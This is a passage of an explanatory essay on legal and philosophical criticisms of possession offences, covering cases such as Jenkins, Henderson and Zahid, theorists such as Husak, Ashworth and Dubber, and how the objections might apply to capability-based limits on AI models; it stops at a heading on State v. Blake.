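# Criticisms of Possession Offences and Whether They Apply to Limits on AI Capabilities

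## What a possession offence is and what its critics object to

A possession offence makes it a crime to have control of a thing, whether or not this causes harm. Drugs and firearms are the usual examples, but legislatures have also created possession offences for burglars' tools, forged documents, hacking software and information useful to terrorists. Legal scholars have objected to these offences on several grounds, and it is an open question how far the same objections apply to rules that restrict AI developers and researchers based on what their systems can do.

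A person can commit a possession offence by doing very little, as the High Court's decision in *Jenkins v Director of Public Prosecutions & Anor* (2020) shows. Police in England stopped Stuart Jenkins's car one evening in October 2018 and found a stun gun in the glove compartment. According to Jenkins, it belonged to his passenger, who had taken it out about ten minutes earlier. When he told her to get it away from him, she put it in the glove compartment, and he drove on, expecting her to take it with her when he dropped her home. Magistrates convicted him of possessing a prohibited weapon under the Firearms Act 1968. The High Court assumed his account was true and still dismissed his appeal.

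Jenkins had not used the stun gun or threatened anyone with it, and no forensic evidence linked him to it. Lady Justice Carr said that knowing about the weapon would not have been enough by itself to justify punishing him, but that he had also controlled where it was by driving the car. He could have insisted that his passenger leave with it, or got out himself if she refused. The wrong, if there was one, was therefore letting the stun gun stay in the car for about ten minutes.

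### Actual and constructive possession

Actual possession is direct physical control, as when a thing is in the holder's hand or pocket. Constructive possession is legal possession of a thing that a person is not carrying but has the power to control, such as a gun elsewhere in their house. Two people can possess the same object at once, according to Open Textbooks, an online collection of course texts, though at least one of them must then possess it constructively.

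In *Henderson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered how far constructive possession extends. Tony Henderson, a Border Patrol agent, surrendered his guns to the FBI as a condition of bail. He then pleaded guilty to distributing marijuana, and federal law barred him from possessing firearms. He asked the FBI to give the guns to a friend who had agreed to buy them. The FBI refused, and government lawyers argued that merely choosing the recipient would amount to constructive possession. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, disagreed. She wrote that constructive possession requires both the power and the intent to control the object, so the test after a transfer is whether the felon can still use the guns or direct their use. Henderson would therefore remain in possession after a sham sale to a compliant friend, but not after a genuine sale.

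The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2016 that the reference to intent means prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to exercise control. The case concerned a man with stolen guns in his home, and the requirement did little to help him because the evidence of his intent was so strong. English prosecutors must prove only that the defendant knowingly had control of the thing and assented to having it, not that he ever consciously decided to possess it. Jenkins's own story would have given an American federal jury more to argue about.

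### How possession becomes an act

Criminal law ordinarily punishes conduct. Lawyers call the outward part of a crime the actus reus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* reports that most writers want one in every offence because they reject thought crimes. Possession fits this requirement badly. The official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Voluntary act includes possession* (1972) acknowledges that possession itself is neither a bodily movement nor an omission, although acquiring or keeping something may involve either.

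The usual American solution comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures to copy. Under section 2.01(4), which Open Textbooks reproduces, possession counts as an act in two situations:

- the possessor "knowingly procured or received the thing possessed"; or
- the possessor was aware of having control of the thing for long enough to have been able to end it.

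Knowing receipt is an act, such as buying or taking the thing. Awareness over time is closer to an omission, since the holder's wrong was keeping the thing after learning of it and having a chance to get rid of it. Someone who finds a packet that a stranger slipped into her bag and hands it over at once has neither knowingly received it nor kept it. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Possession as voluntary act* (1961) and Hawaii's code contain the same rule.

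The wording does not specify how long is long enough. English courts do not apply the Model Penal Code, but one of their cases gives an idea of how demanding the expectation can be. Shooting UK, a trade publication, reported that a jury convicted Paul Clarke, a former soldier, of possession after he handed in a sawn-off shotgun at a police station. He said he had found it in a bag in his garden four days earlier. He had faced five years in prison but received a 12-month suspended sentence. The judge told him that he should have asked the police to come and collect the gun right away.

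### Fault, strict liability and reversed burdens

Besides the act, the prosecution must usually prove a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. This is called the fault requirement, or mens rea. On the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person intends a result if she acts in order to bring it about, and is reckless if she is aware of a risk and takes it without justification. Knowledge falls between the two and means awareness of the relevant fact, for instance that the tablets in one's pocket are heroin. Negligence, the lowest grade of fault, means failing to notice something that would have made a reasonable person stop. Some theorists think negligence should never be enough for a crime.

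Strict liability is criminal liability without proof of fault on at least one element of the offence. In possession cases, the element at issue is often the nature of the object. Legal systems differ widely in how they treat a person who knows she has an object but not what it is. The New Jersey Courts' *Possession* (2018), a standard jury instruction, treats her as possessing the object only if she knows what it is. Hawaii's courts require knowledge of the object itself but only recklessness about the qualities that make it illegal, such as its being a firearm. English courts require no fault about whether the object is a firearm.

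The appeal judges in *Zahid v R* applied that English rule in 2010. Police had found two expanding bullets in Nasir Zahid's jacket and 38 more in a washbag at his house. He said that he had picked up a package outside his front door and taken it for bolts or screws that workmen had left behind. The trial judge ruled that such a belief was no defence, and Zahid pleaded guilty. The judge then heard his evidence for sentencing, called the story "utterly improbable" and imprisoned him for 30 months, so he is a poor example of an innocent holder. But his conviction would have stood even if his story had been true.

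The judges relied on Mr Justice Auld's reasoning in *R v Bradish* (1990). Auld had argued that weapons of this kind are so dangerous that they must be tightly controlled, and that a defence of ignorance would be easy to fake, since a gangster could claim he thought his violin case held a violin. He acknowledged the argument that innocent carriers risked unfair conviction, but held that protecting the public outweighed it. Lord Pearce had been more lenient in a drugs case, *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969). He thought that people do not possess what others have planted on them. He also thought that the owner of a parcel does not possess its contents if they are of a wholly different kind from what he supposed, provided that he received the parcel innocently and had no reasonable chance to look inside. But a person who is mistaken only about the quality of the contents still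 possesses them, as when he believes that heroin tablets are aspirin.

Legislators can also reverse the burden of proof, a middle course between requiring proof of fault and doing without it. The prosecution proves possession, and the defendant must then show her innocence on some further point. Under the UK's Firearms Act 1982, for instance, a person with an imitation gun that is readily convertible into a real one has a defence if she shows that she did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that it was.

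The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses terrorism law to illustrate an odd result of reversing the burden of proof. Suppose it is a crime to possess information useful to terrorists with the intention of committing acts of terror. If the legislature makes defendants disprove the intention, it seems to violate the presumption of innocence. If it instead removes the intention from the offence, the prosecution must again prove every element, so the apparent violation disappears, but defendants have even less protection than they had under the reversed burden. Victor Tadros and some other philosophers conclude that the presumption must require proof of the wrong that lawmakers had in mind when they created the offence.

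### Three kinds of possession offence

Simple possession requires only control of the thing and whatever knowledge the particular law demands. Jenkins, Zahid and Clarke were all guilty of this. For possession with intent to do harm, the prosecution must also prove a purpose, such as endangering life. A person can be guilty of failing to keep a dangerous thing safe even if she is fully entitled to have it, because the offence lies in how she keeps it, for example in leaving a loaded gun where a child can reach it. Some theorists accept offences of intent and of failed safekeeping but reject many simple possession offences that rest on risk alone.

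Proof of intent can also greatly lengthen a sentence. The Metropolitan Police's *Gun removed from streets as two jailed for firearms offences* reports the outcomes of one London investigation. A woman who pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm and ammunition received a suspended sentence of 18 months. A man convicted of possessing a firearm and ammunition with intent to endanger life, and of transferring them, received nine and a half years. The comparison is rough, because his conviction for the transfer and her guilty plea must explain part of the gap.

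### The four criticisms

Critics of overcriminalization, who argue that the state has too many crimes or punishes conduct that does not deserve it, often object to possession offences. One criticism is that these offences punish a status. Critics argue that having something is a condition, and that a legislature cannot turn it into an act by declaring it one. The Model Penal Code's answer is that the holder could have got rid of the thing, which is more convincing for some holders than for others.

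Critics also object that a simple possession offence can catch innocent holders along with the person who is planning a murder. Some innocent holders do not know what they have, and others know but are no danger to anyone, like the imagined owner in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who keeps a gun safely because he likes how it looks on the wall.

Critics also object to the discretion these laws give police and prosecutors. Possession is common and fairly easy to prove, so officials cannot pursue every case and have to choose, perhaps on discriminatory grounds. In *Policing Possession* (2001), the legal scholar Markus Dubber tied such offences to the American "war on crime".

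The remaining criticism is that a possession offence can criminalise people who need the thing for their work. Many objects are dual-use, meaning they have both lawful and harmful uses. A ban on lock picks applies to locksmiths as well as burglars unless it includes a purpose defence, which excuses people who have the thing for a lawful reason such as research or testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in the law on accomplices: if shopkeepers became criminals merely by realising that a customer might misuse their goods, they would have to risk prosecution or close.

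Laws that cover harmless owners and lawful users are overbroad in the general sense, because they reach people or conduct outside the reason for having them. American lawyers also use "overbreadth" for a narrower free-speech doctrine, which the US Supreme Court restated in 2023. A court will hold a law invalid on its face if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep". The defendant in that case had broken a law against encouraging illegal immigration. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Hansen* explains that his own communications were fraudulent and that he did not claim the Constitution protected them. He argued that the law was too broad to apply to anyone. Courts let a defendant rely on other people's interests in this way only where a law might deter protected speech. He lost because the Court read the law as covering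 only purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific illegal acts. The owner of a knife or a stun gun could not normally make this argument, since keeping a weapon is not speech, but someone with a prohibited text or image might be able to.

### Capability-based limits on AI

A capability-based limit is a rule that applies to an AI system because of what the system can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. For example, a legislature might forbid companies to keep a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, or let them keep it only under tight security. Having such a model resembles possession in several respects. The rule applies before any harm occurs and depends on a property of the thing held. Whoever has the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, can run it or decide who else may. That is close to what the US Supreme Court looked for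 in Henderson's case, the ability to use a thing or direct its use. Everyone with a copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has that ability. As with possession, holders may not know exactly what they have. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only by red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it produce the harm its makers want to prevent. Until they do, they may know they have the model without knowing everything it can do.

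## The theorists' tests for punishing possession, and the defence of possession laws

Each of the four criticisms applies to certain possession offences, but none provides a test for which offences a legislature may keep. Several legal philosophers have proposed one. The most detailed comes from the American philosopher Douglas Husak, whose book *Overcriminalization* (2008) sets out seven constraints that every criminal law should meet.

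### Husak's seven constraints

Husak draws four of the constraints from the criminal law itself, because he thinks lawmakers already rely on them whenever they defend punishment. A criminal law must aim to prevent a nontrivial harm or evil, the conduct must in some sense be wrongful, the offender must deserve the punishment, and the state carries the burden of justifying it. In his review of *Overcriminalization*, the legal philosopher John Gardner doubted that any of these constraints would restrain a zealous legislator.

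A ban on stun guns aims to prevent injuries, so it passes the harm constraint no matter how few it prevents. Gardner objects that the constraint only concerns what legislators are trying to do, and legislators always believe they are trying to prevent something bad.

The wrongfulness constraint looks more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to guns. If a legislature may criminalise only moral wrongs, and owning a gun is not one, then it may not ban guns, however much harm a ban would prevent. But Husak allows some offences that are wrong only because the law prohibits them, and Gardner thinks this makes the constraint circular. Once we have decided that a gun ban is morally acceptable, breaking it is wrong, so that wrongness cannot help us decide whether the ban is acceptable.

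Gardner makes a similar objection about desert. Husak says the reasons for a prohibition must also justify the hardship and stigma of punishment. Gardner replies that nobody deserves punishment for breaking a law unless the law was justified, so the law's justification has to come first. This seems too simple for possession cases. One can think a ban on expanding bullets is a good law and still think that a man who honestly mistook the bullets for bolts, as Nasir Zahid claimed he did, deserves no punishment.

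Husak thinks the burden of proof falls first on legislators. Because punishment infringes a right, they would have to show that a possession ban is needed before owners had to show that it is not. Gardner agrees that legislators owe the public reasons for acting, but he thinks they also owe reasons for failing to act.

The other three constraints come from outside the criminal law. Husak modelled them on "intermediate scrutiny", a standard that American judges use to review some laws. The state must have a substantial interest in the law, the law must directly advance that interest, and it must go no further than necessary. The Supreme Court often asks only whether a criminal law has a rational basis, which Husak considers too low a standard for a law that can send people to prison.

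Most possession laws would meet the state interest requirement, since preventing shootings is clearly important. It is less clear that they directly advance that interest. Gardner points out that banning an activity often drives it underground, where it becomes more profitable and harder to supervise. A flat ban would probably have the most difficulty meeting the necessity requirement, because a legislature would have to consider whether licensing, confiscation or an offence limited to people with harmful intentions would work as well.

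Husak's constraints may also permit too much. *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* argues that new British terrorism and money-laundering offences are compatible with the constraints if they are seen as protecting the vulnerability of potential victims. If that is right, Husak's theory may legitimise laws that he wanted to limit.

### Offences that only create risk

Husak adds further conditions for crimes that create a risk of harm without necessarily causing any. He worked out an early version of these conditions in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995). Nonconsummate offences, such as drunk driving, do not always cause harm when someone commits them, unlike consummate offences such as murder and arson. Husak counts most possession offences as nonconsummate, but he thinks there may be a few exceptions, such as illegally possessing radioactive materials,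 which is harmful whatever the holder does with them.

These offences fit awkwardly with the liberal view that criminal law should only protect individual rights, which Husak otherwise shares with the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Suppose Green has a set of burglar's tools. Husak thinks it is better to say that Green has violated nobody's rights, rather than his neighbour's or those of everyone he might burgle, and that the state may still punish him because he has made a violation more likely. However, almost anything could make harm more likely. People who drop out of school may be more likely to victimise others than people who stay, and few would want to imprison them for it. Husak therefore proposed five principles to limit crimes of risk.

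The harm at risk must be one that the state could justifiably punish people for causing on purpose. Bans on guns and bombs easily satisfy this principle, but some arguments for drug laws do not. The legal scholar John Kaplan defended drug prohibition partly as a way to keep people productive. Husak replies that deliberate laziness is not and should not be a crime, so the state may not punish people for using something that might make them lazy.

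The offender must also be culpable with respect to that harm, which is hard to show for simple possession. Drug laws typically require that the holder knows he has a drug, but they require no fault about anything that might follow. Husak gives the example of babies born dependent on drugs. Preventing this is a good reason for some criminal law, but it is hard to see how men or infertile women who use drugs are even negligent about it. He accepts that the principle has radical implications for other offences, such as drunk driving, where courts usually enforce the law without proof of fault.

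The prohibited conduct must increase the risk, and showing this may take data. Husak says the relevant figure is the percentage of drug users who are criminals, not the percentage of criminals who use drugs. Because the increase in risk will vary from person to person, he thinks a defendant should be able to show that his own conduct did not make the harm more likely. The Model Penal Code has a defence of this kind for offensive weapons, which applies if the circumstances rule out any purpose or likelihood of unlawful use.

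The conduct must not be too remote from the harm either. Many people who get drunk in bars take a taxi home, so making it a crime to get drunk in a bar would punish people who were going to act responsibly. A ban on possessing guns would likewise punish owners who would never fire at anyone.

More tentatively, Husak would excuse people who undo their own contribution to the risk. On his view, someone who takes control of an illegal weapon to destroy it or surrender it to the police should not be guilty of possessing it. Paul Clarke, who kept a shotgun for four days before taking it to a police station, could have argued that this exception covered him.

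The 2008 book reduces the conditions to four. The risk must be substantial, the law must reduce it, the harm must be one that the state could punish people for causing deliberately, and the offender must be culpable with respect to that harm.

### Ashworth's argument against risk-based possession offences

In 2011 Andrew Ashworth, an English criminal lawyer, more directly criticised possession offences that exist to reduce the risk of a serious harm but do not require any intention to cause it. He argued that many of them conflict with basic criminal law doctrine, exceed the proper limits of endangerment offences and create problems in sentencing.

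The basic doctrine is that a crime consists of conduct that causes a result, with fault. Ashworth (2017), in *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility*, breaks this down into three tenets:

- People are responsible for what they do, and not for what others do and they fail to prevent.
- If an informed adult of sound mind freely chooses to do something, nobody else causes her to do it.
- There should be no criminal liability without fault.

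He says many risk-based possession offences satisfy none of these. Stuart Jenkins's crime was failing to remove a stun gun from his car, which is closer to not preventing something than to doing it. The weapon would have injured someone only if somebody had chosen to use it. English courts will also convict a person who doesn't know that the object in his bag is a firearm.

Ashworth admits that the tenets have many exceptions. The common law developed the crimes of attempt, conspiracy and incitement so that the authorities could act before harm was done. But those crimes generally require the defendant to intend that someone commit an offence, and an attempt also requires going beyond mere preparation. A person who simply owns a gun may have no such intention and may have prepared nothing.

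Possession offences and laws against dangerous driving both apply even when nobody is hurt, but the justification for dangerous driving laws may not extend to possession. In *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, the philosopher R. A. Duff defines endangerment as creating a risk of harm as a side-effect of something one means to do. A reckless driver on his way to a meeting has already put other people in danger, and it is partly luck if he arrives without hitting anyone. But a gun in a locked cabinet normally endangers nobody until someone decides to take it out.

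Duff also distinguishes between being dangerous and endangering people. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, he gives the example of a man with an infectious disease. Visitors to the man's sickbed might catch it, but he endangers them only if he fails to do something he should do to protect them, such as isolating himself. Similarly, a man with a violent temper may be dangerous without yet having endangered anyone. A possession offence may therefore convict someone because of what people like him tend to do with guns.

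Sentencing is difficult because a possession conviction establishes so little. According to Duff, cases of endangerment vary in how probable the harm was, how unreasonable it was to take the risk, and how much of it the person foresaw. In a driving case, the judge can usually assess these from how the defendant drove. A conviction for simple possession may leave all three open, so the judge has to investigate the defendant's purposes after the verdict, as happened in Zahid's case. Around 1980, English courts sometimes imposed only moderate fines on people who had not realised that their guns were prohibited. Parliament later set a minimum sentence of five years in prison for many prohibited firearms, unless there are exceptional circumstances. Five years may be fair for someone who stores guns for a gang, but prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant did this.

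Ashworth accepts possession offences that require proof of a further intent, because the prosecution must then show that the holder had already decided to do wrong. He also accepts those that punish failure to safeguard a dangerous object. An owner who fails to safeguard it has breached her own duty, and harm could follow without any further decision by her.

### Answering for later choices

Both exceptions depend on a view about when one person must answer for a choice that nobody has made yet. A. P. Simester and Andreas von Hirsch developed such a view in *Crimes, Harms and Wrongs* (2011). They call a harm remote when it will occur only if something else happens after the prohibited conduct, and they focus especially on cases where that later event is a free choice.

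Sometimes the harm depends on the holder's own later choice. I may own a kitchen knife and one day decide to stab someone with it. Simester and von Hirsch object to punishing me now because I might, since that treats me as though I could not be trusted to decide against it. The objection is weaker if I already intend the stabbing. I could still change my mind, but the state would be responding to a decision I had made rather than to a prediction about me.

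In other cases, somebody else makes the choice. Simester and von Hirsch think a person should answer for another's choice only if they involved themselves in it, for example by encouraging or helping the other person, or if they had a special duty to prevent it. Selling a gun to a man so that he can rob a bank is a clear case of involvement. The case is harder if the seller only wants the money but knows that the customer is planning a robbery. Husak notes that criminal lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough, and he does not settle the question.

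Theft is the most important case for possession laws, because a dangerous person can steal a weapon from a harmless owner. The owner has not encouraged the thief, so on this view she should answer for the thief's later crimes only if she had a duty to guard the weapon. She plausibly had that duty if the weapon was dangerous enough, but this supports a crime of careless storage more obviously than a crime of ownership.

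### The case for punishing possession

Defenders of possession laws can reply that all this gives too little weight to the victims. Ashworth himself acknowledges that preventive offences allow the police to step in before much harm occurs. This matters most when the harm is irreversible and there is little time between possession and use. A man with a finished bomb may need only seconds to set it off. If officers can act only once he has begun an attempt, they will probably be too late.

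The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lawmakers who refuse on principle to pursue prevention may decline to create crimes that would prevent a great deal of harm, which could be worse than prosecuting some people for trivial things. Some philosophers go further and doubt that any constraints on criminalization are absolute. They would have legislators weigh everything relevant about each proposed law, including how many harmless people it would catch and how many deaths it would prevent.

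Intent is also hard to prove. A would-be poisoner who tells nobody about his plans may leave no evidence of them, and he can invent an innocent explanation for the poison. This was Mr Justice Auld's concern about the gangster with the violin case.

The Explosive Substances Act 1883 is a compromise under which the prosecution must first show that a person knowingly had an explosive in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that his purpose was not lawful. He is then guilty unless he persuades the jury that his purpose was lawful. A majority of the UK Supreme Court (2020) held that private experiment and self-education can be lawful purposes, so the defence is open to amateurs as well as professional chemists.

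Legislators may also use possession as a proxy for wrongdoing that is harder to detect or prove. It is much easier to show that someone had burglar's tools than that he committed or planned a burglary. *Proxy Crimes*, by the legal scholars Piotr Bystranowski and Murat Mungan, discusses this practice of punishing one kind of conduct to target another. It can make law enforcement more efficient, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people should receive only the punishment they deserve. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee has considered whether proxy crimes are a form of overcriminalization, since a person can commit one without doing the wrong it stands for.

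The critics reply that even if every burglar owns burglar's tools, most people who own such tools may not be burglars. Husak's warning about percentages applies here. The critics also argue that a proxy works best for things with almost no innocent use, such as an assembled pipe bomb, and much worse for dual-use objects such as crowbars.

Critics also object that proxy offences get around the presumption of innocence. On Victor Tadros's view, that presumption would require the prosecution to prove the planned burglary itself. Easily proved charges also affect cases that never reach trial. Gardner reports Husak's concern that prosecutors can use convenient fallback charges to pressure defendants into pleading guilty.

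A more general defence of these laws is that people are bad judges of their own risk. Many drivers wrongly think they can drive safely after a few drinks, and a gun owner may be just as wrong about his temper or how securely he stores his gun. It may therefore be reasonable to make everyone follow one rule, including the few who would be safe without it. But legislators can misjudge risks too, especially just after a frightening crime, so they also need evidence for their judgments.

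### A hypothetical with numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people own a certain device and that ten of them will each use it to injure one person unless someone stops them. Nobody can tell in advance which ten. Under a flat ban, the police find every owner and the courts convict them all. Under an intent-based offence, prosecutors prove a harmful intention in time against four of the ten, and the courts convict nobody by mistake.

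| | Flat ban | Intent-based offence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 10 | 4 |
| Harmless owners convicted | 990 | 0 |
| Injuries, if each attack injures one person | 0 | 6 |
| Deaths, if each attack kills 2,000 people | 0 | 12,000 |

When each attack injures one person, the ban prevents six more injuries than the intent-based offence and convicts 990 more harmless people. That is 165 more harmless people convicted for each additional injury prevented, which is very hard to defend. When each attack kills 2,000 people, the ban saves about 12 lives for every harmless person it convicts.

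The objection from remoteness weakens as the harm grows. In both versions, an owner chosen at random has a 1% chance of being an attacker, but in the second this amounts to 20 expected deaths per owner. It would be strange to call that risk insubstantial. The argument that a narrower law would do as well is also much weaker, since six attacks still happen under the narrower law. It is even easier to argue that a harmless owner does wrong by keeping the device once she knows what it is, because a thief could kill 2,000 people with it and she may lose very little by giving it up.

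Other objections still apply when the potential harm is greater. An owner who does not know what she has is no more to blame, and a wrongful conviction is worse for her if the legislature raises the penalty to match the harm. If the police can investigate only 50 of the owners, they still have to choose which 50, and a higher number of potential deaths does not make their choice fairer.

The objection about lawful work may get stronger. Suppose 100 of the harmless owners are using the device to develop protection against attacks. This protection is worth far more when an attack would kill thousands, and a ban without a purpose defence would stop their work.

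The example also assumes that conviction is necessary. If officers confiscated all 1,000 devices, they would stop the same ten attacks without convicting anyone. A legislature could avoid some of the convictions by announcing the ban and giving people a month to hand in their devices. If 900 of the harmless owners did so and the ten attackers did not, 100 people would be left to prosecute. One in ten of them would be an attacker, compared with one in a hundred originally, and the other 90 would at least have ignored a clear warning.

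All of this depends on the ban working. Attackers have the most reason to hide their devices, so the police may find the harmless owners more easily. If the police found all 990 harmless owners but only four of the ten attackers, the ban would stop no more attacks than the intent-based offence, whether each attack injured one person or killed 2,000.

### The 2025 executive order

The US government has also shown concern about overcriminalization, mainly in federal regulations. In his 1995 article, Husak cited an estimate that the government could enforce more than 300,000 federal regulations through the criminal law. On 9 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*. It describes strict liability offences as "generally disfavored" and directs agencies to consider civil enforcement for them instead of prosecution. According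 to the order, criminal prosecution is most appropriate for people who know, or can be presumed to know, what a regulation prohibits or requires and choose not to comply.

The order gave agencies a year to list the regulatory offences they enforce, with the penalties and required state of mind for each. New regulations that would create strict liability crimes must get extra White House review. Agencies also had to publish guidance on when they will refer a suspected violation to the Justice Department, taking into account the harm or risk involved, what the person stood to gain, any specialised knowledge he had, and whether he knew his conduct was unlawful. They began publishing this guidance in the summer of 2025, and the lists were due in May 2026.

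The order probably has little effect on possession offences. It covers crimes that depend on regulations, whereas the main federal drug and gun possession offences are in statutes, and most of those offences already require knowledge. The order also exempts laws and regulations related to national security or defence.

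## Drug possession in New York and Washington State

State prosecutors bring most American drug possession cases, so the 2025 executive order does not affect them. New York and Washington show how state possession laws work in practice. Markus Dubber used New York's laws and arrest figures to argue that possession offences had changed the purpose of American criminal law. In 2021 Washington's highest court struck down a drug law that allowed the state to convict people who did not know they had drugs.

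### Possession as the new vagrancy

For centuries, English and American vagrancy laws let the police arrest people they found suspicious without showing that they had done anything in particular. An ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, covered "habitual loafers", common gamblers, and people who could work but lived on the earnings of their wives or children. The legal writer Christopher Tiedeman wrote in 1886 that officers would arrest a stranger they took for a criminal, and a magistrate would threaten him with jail unless he left town within 24 hours. After the Civil War, southern officials used vagrancy laws to control newly freed black people, though the laws often did not mention race.

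The US Supreme Court struck down Jacksonville's vagrancy ordinance in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972). Dubber argues that possession offences took over from vagrancy and served the police better. Vagrants were out in public, but people can possess things at home, so the police can search there too. Vagrants usually faced short jail terms, while some possession offences carried life sentences. Courts also had less reason to object to a law that named a thing instead of a type of person.

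Possession is easy to detect because a search for one thing often turns up another. In *New York v. Belton* (1981), a state trooper stopped a car for speeding, smelled marijuana and arrested everyone inside. He then found cocaine in a passenger's jacket. Possession can also be easy to prove. New York law presumed that people in the same car or room as illegal drugs knowingly possessed them, leaving defendants to show otherwise.

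Some defences do not apply to possession either. Dubber imagines a passenger who grabs a gun from under the driver's seat and shoots a carjacker in the leg. New York law would excuse the shooting as self-defence, but the passenger would still be guilty of possessing the gun without a licence.

Dubber concludes that the state uses possession offences to remove people it considers dangerous, regardless of what they have done. Under medieval law, a householder had to pay only after his dog or axe had done harm. A modern possessor is liable because the law attributes the object's danger to him. New York's gun laws also barred felons and non-citizens from having guns, regardless of whether the individual was dangerous. Dubber thinks this punishes two statuses, being a felon and being in possession.

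Dubber makes a better case about how officials use these laws than about why legislators pass them. A legislator may vote to ban cocaine only because she wants people to use less of it. Dubber also points out that a harmless person with an unlicensed gun is as guilty as a dangerous one. If so, the statute does not single out dangerous people, and police and prosecutors have to do that when they decide whom to search and charge.

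### Prosecutors and guilty pleas

Dubber counted 153 possession offences in New York, of which 115 were felonies and eleven carried a maximum sentence of life in prison. They covered drugs, weapons, stolen property, forged documents and much else. In 1998 they accounted for 17.9% of all arrests in the state and one in five prison or jail sentences.

| New York State possession cases, 1998 | Number | Share of arrests |
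|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 106,565 | 100% |
| Prison or jail sentences | 33,219 | 31.2% |
| Verdicts by a judge or jury | 295 | 0.3% |
| Acquittals | 129 | 0.1% |

Judges and juries convicted in at most 166 of these cases. Even if all 166 were locked up, they would have made up only one in 200 of the people sent to prison or jail for possession, so almost everyone else must have pleaded guilty. Judges and juries acquitted in 44% of the cases they decided, which is surprising if possession is so easy to prove, although defendants with good arguments were probably the most willing to go to trial.

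The legal scholar William Stuntz explained in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) how broad offences give prosecutors this much power. Legislators want voters to see them as tough on crime, and they risk little by writing a law too broadly because they can rely on prosecutors to leave sympathetic people alone. Prosecutors like broad laws because they make convictions easier to get. Judges could resist, but they see only the cases that prosecutors bring, and they have little to decide when a defendant pleads guilty.

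Stuntz describes two ways a legislature can deal with an element of a crime that is hard to prove. It can create a second crime without that element, and trust prosecutors to charge it when they believe the element is present. It can also replace the element with a proxy that is easier to prove. Drug laws do both. Simple possession lets a prosecutor convict a suspected dealer without proving that he meant to sell. Other laws impose higher sentences for larger quantities, using quantity as a proxy for dealing. Andrew Ashworth would accept an offence of possession with intent to supply, but a prosecutor who can get a similar sentence for quantity alone has little reason to prove intent.

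Plea bargaining makes this power much greater. Suppose a woman faces 20 years in prison if a jury convicts her, and she has a 70% chance of acquittal. Her expected sentence at trial is six years, so she may well accept an offer of five, even though she would probably have won. If the maximum were two years, her expected sentence would be about seven months, and she would have no reason to accept the same offer. Prosecutors can therefore get a guilty plea in a weak case if the legislature has given them a severe enough charge to threaten.

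Two of Dubber's cases show how a possession charge can replace one that is harder to prove. A New York court acquitted a man of burglary but convicted him of possessing the goods stolen in it. The judge called him a professional burglar and sentenced him to 25 years to life. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), a Michigan prosecutor suggested to the US Supreme Court that prosecutors had no need to charge a more complicated drug crime when possession alone could bring life without parole.

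Prosecutors can also choose to be lenient. Jonathan Simon, a law professor writing on Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, says progressive prosecutors in some American cities have gone easier on drug cases. But he adds that the harsh laws are still largely in place, so a less lenient successor could use them again.

### Punishing addiction and punishing possession

The US Supreme Court has limited states' power to punish people for a status. California had made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", punishable by at least 90 days in jail. Los Angeles police arrested Lawrence Robinson after seeing what looked like needle marks on his arms. He denied ever using narcotics and said the marks came from an allergy. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him for being an addict even if they did not believe he had used drugs in the city.

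In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court held that imprisoning people for being addicted to narcotics was cruel and unusual punishment. Under the California law, an addict could be guilty without ever having touched a drug in the state. Justice Potter Stewart compared addiction to other illnesses and wrote that even one day in prison would be too much for "having a common cold". But he also said that states could punish people for making, selling, buying or possessing narcotics.

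Robinson's lawyer, McMorris, thought this distinction could not last. *Can we punish for the acts of addiction?* (McMorris, 1970) argued that if the state may not punish addiction, it may not punish the acts that addiction causes, including possession. An addict can hardly avoid having drugs at some point. Laws against public drunkenness raised the same problem for alcoholics, and one opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Budd v. California* (1966) urged the Court to decide it.

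In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Leroy Powell, an alcoholic, for being drunk in public. Four justices said that Texas had punished him for going out drunk on a particular occasion, not for being an alcoholic. Four others would have reversed the conviction because they thought he could not help being drunk in public. Justice Byron White cast the deciding vote against Powell but did not fully agree with either group. He doubted that a state could punish an addict for using drugs if it could not punish the addiction, but he thought Powell had not shown that he was unable to stay off the streets.

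White's reasoning might have protected some addicts from possession charges, but it never became the law. In 2024 the Court relied on *Powell* when it allowed an Oregon city to punish homeless people for camping on public land. Possession offences have survived largely because judges treat possession as an act, like buying or using, so someone who keeps heroin because he is addicted to it can still be guilty.

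Defendants also tried other constitutional arguments. *Race, the Academy, and The Constitution of the War on Drugs* (Capers and Bellin, 2025) reviews legal scholar David Pozen's history of these attempts. Before 1917, many courts recognised a right to possess alcohol for private use, and a Kentucky court said in 1909 that what a man drinks or owns is his own business if he does not invade the rights of others. The US Supreme Court rejected a constitutional right to possess liquor for personal use in 1917. Drug defendants won a few cases in the 1960s and 1970s by appealing to privacy or to the ban on cruel punishment, but later courts overturned or ignored most of those decisions.

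The Supreme Court protected the private possession of obscene material in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), but it relied on the First Amendment and said that states could still ban the possession of narcotics, guns and stolen goods.

### State v. Blake

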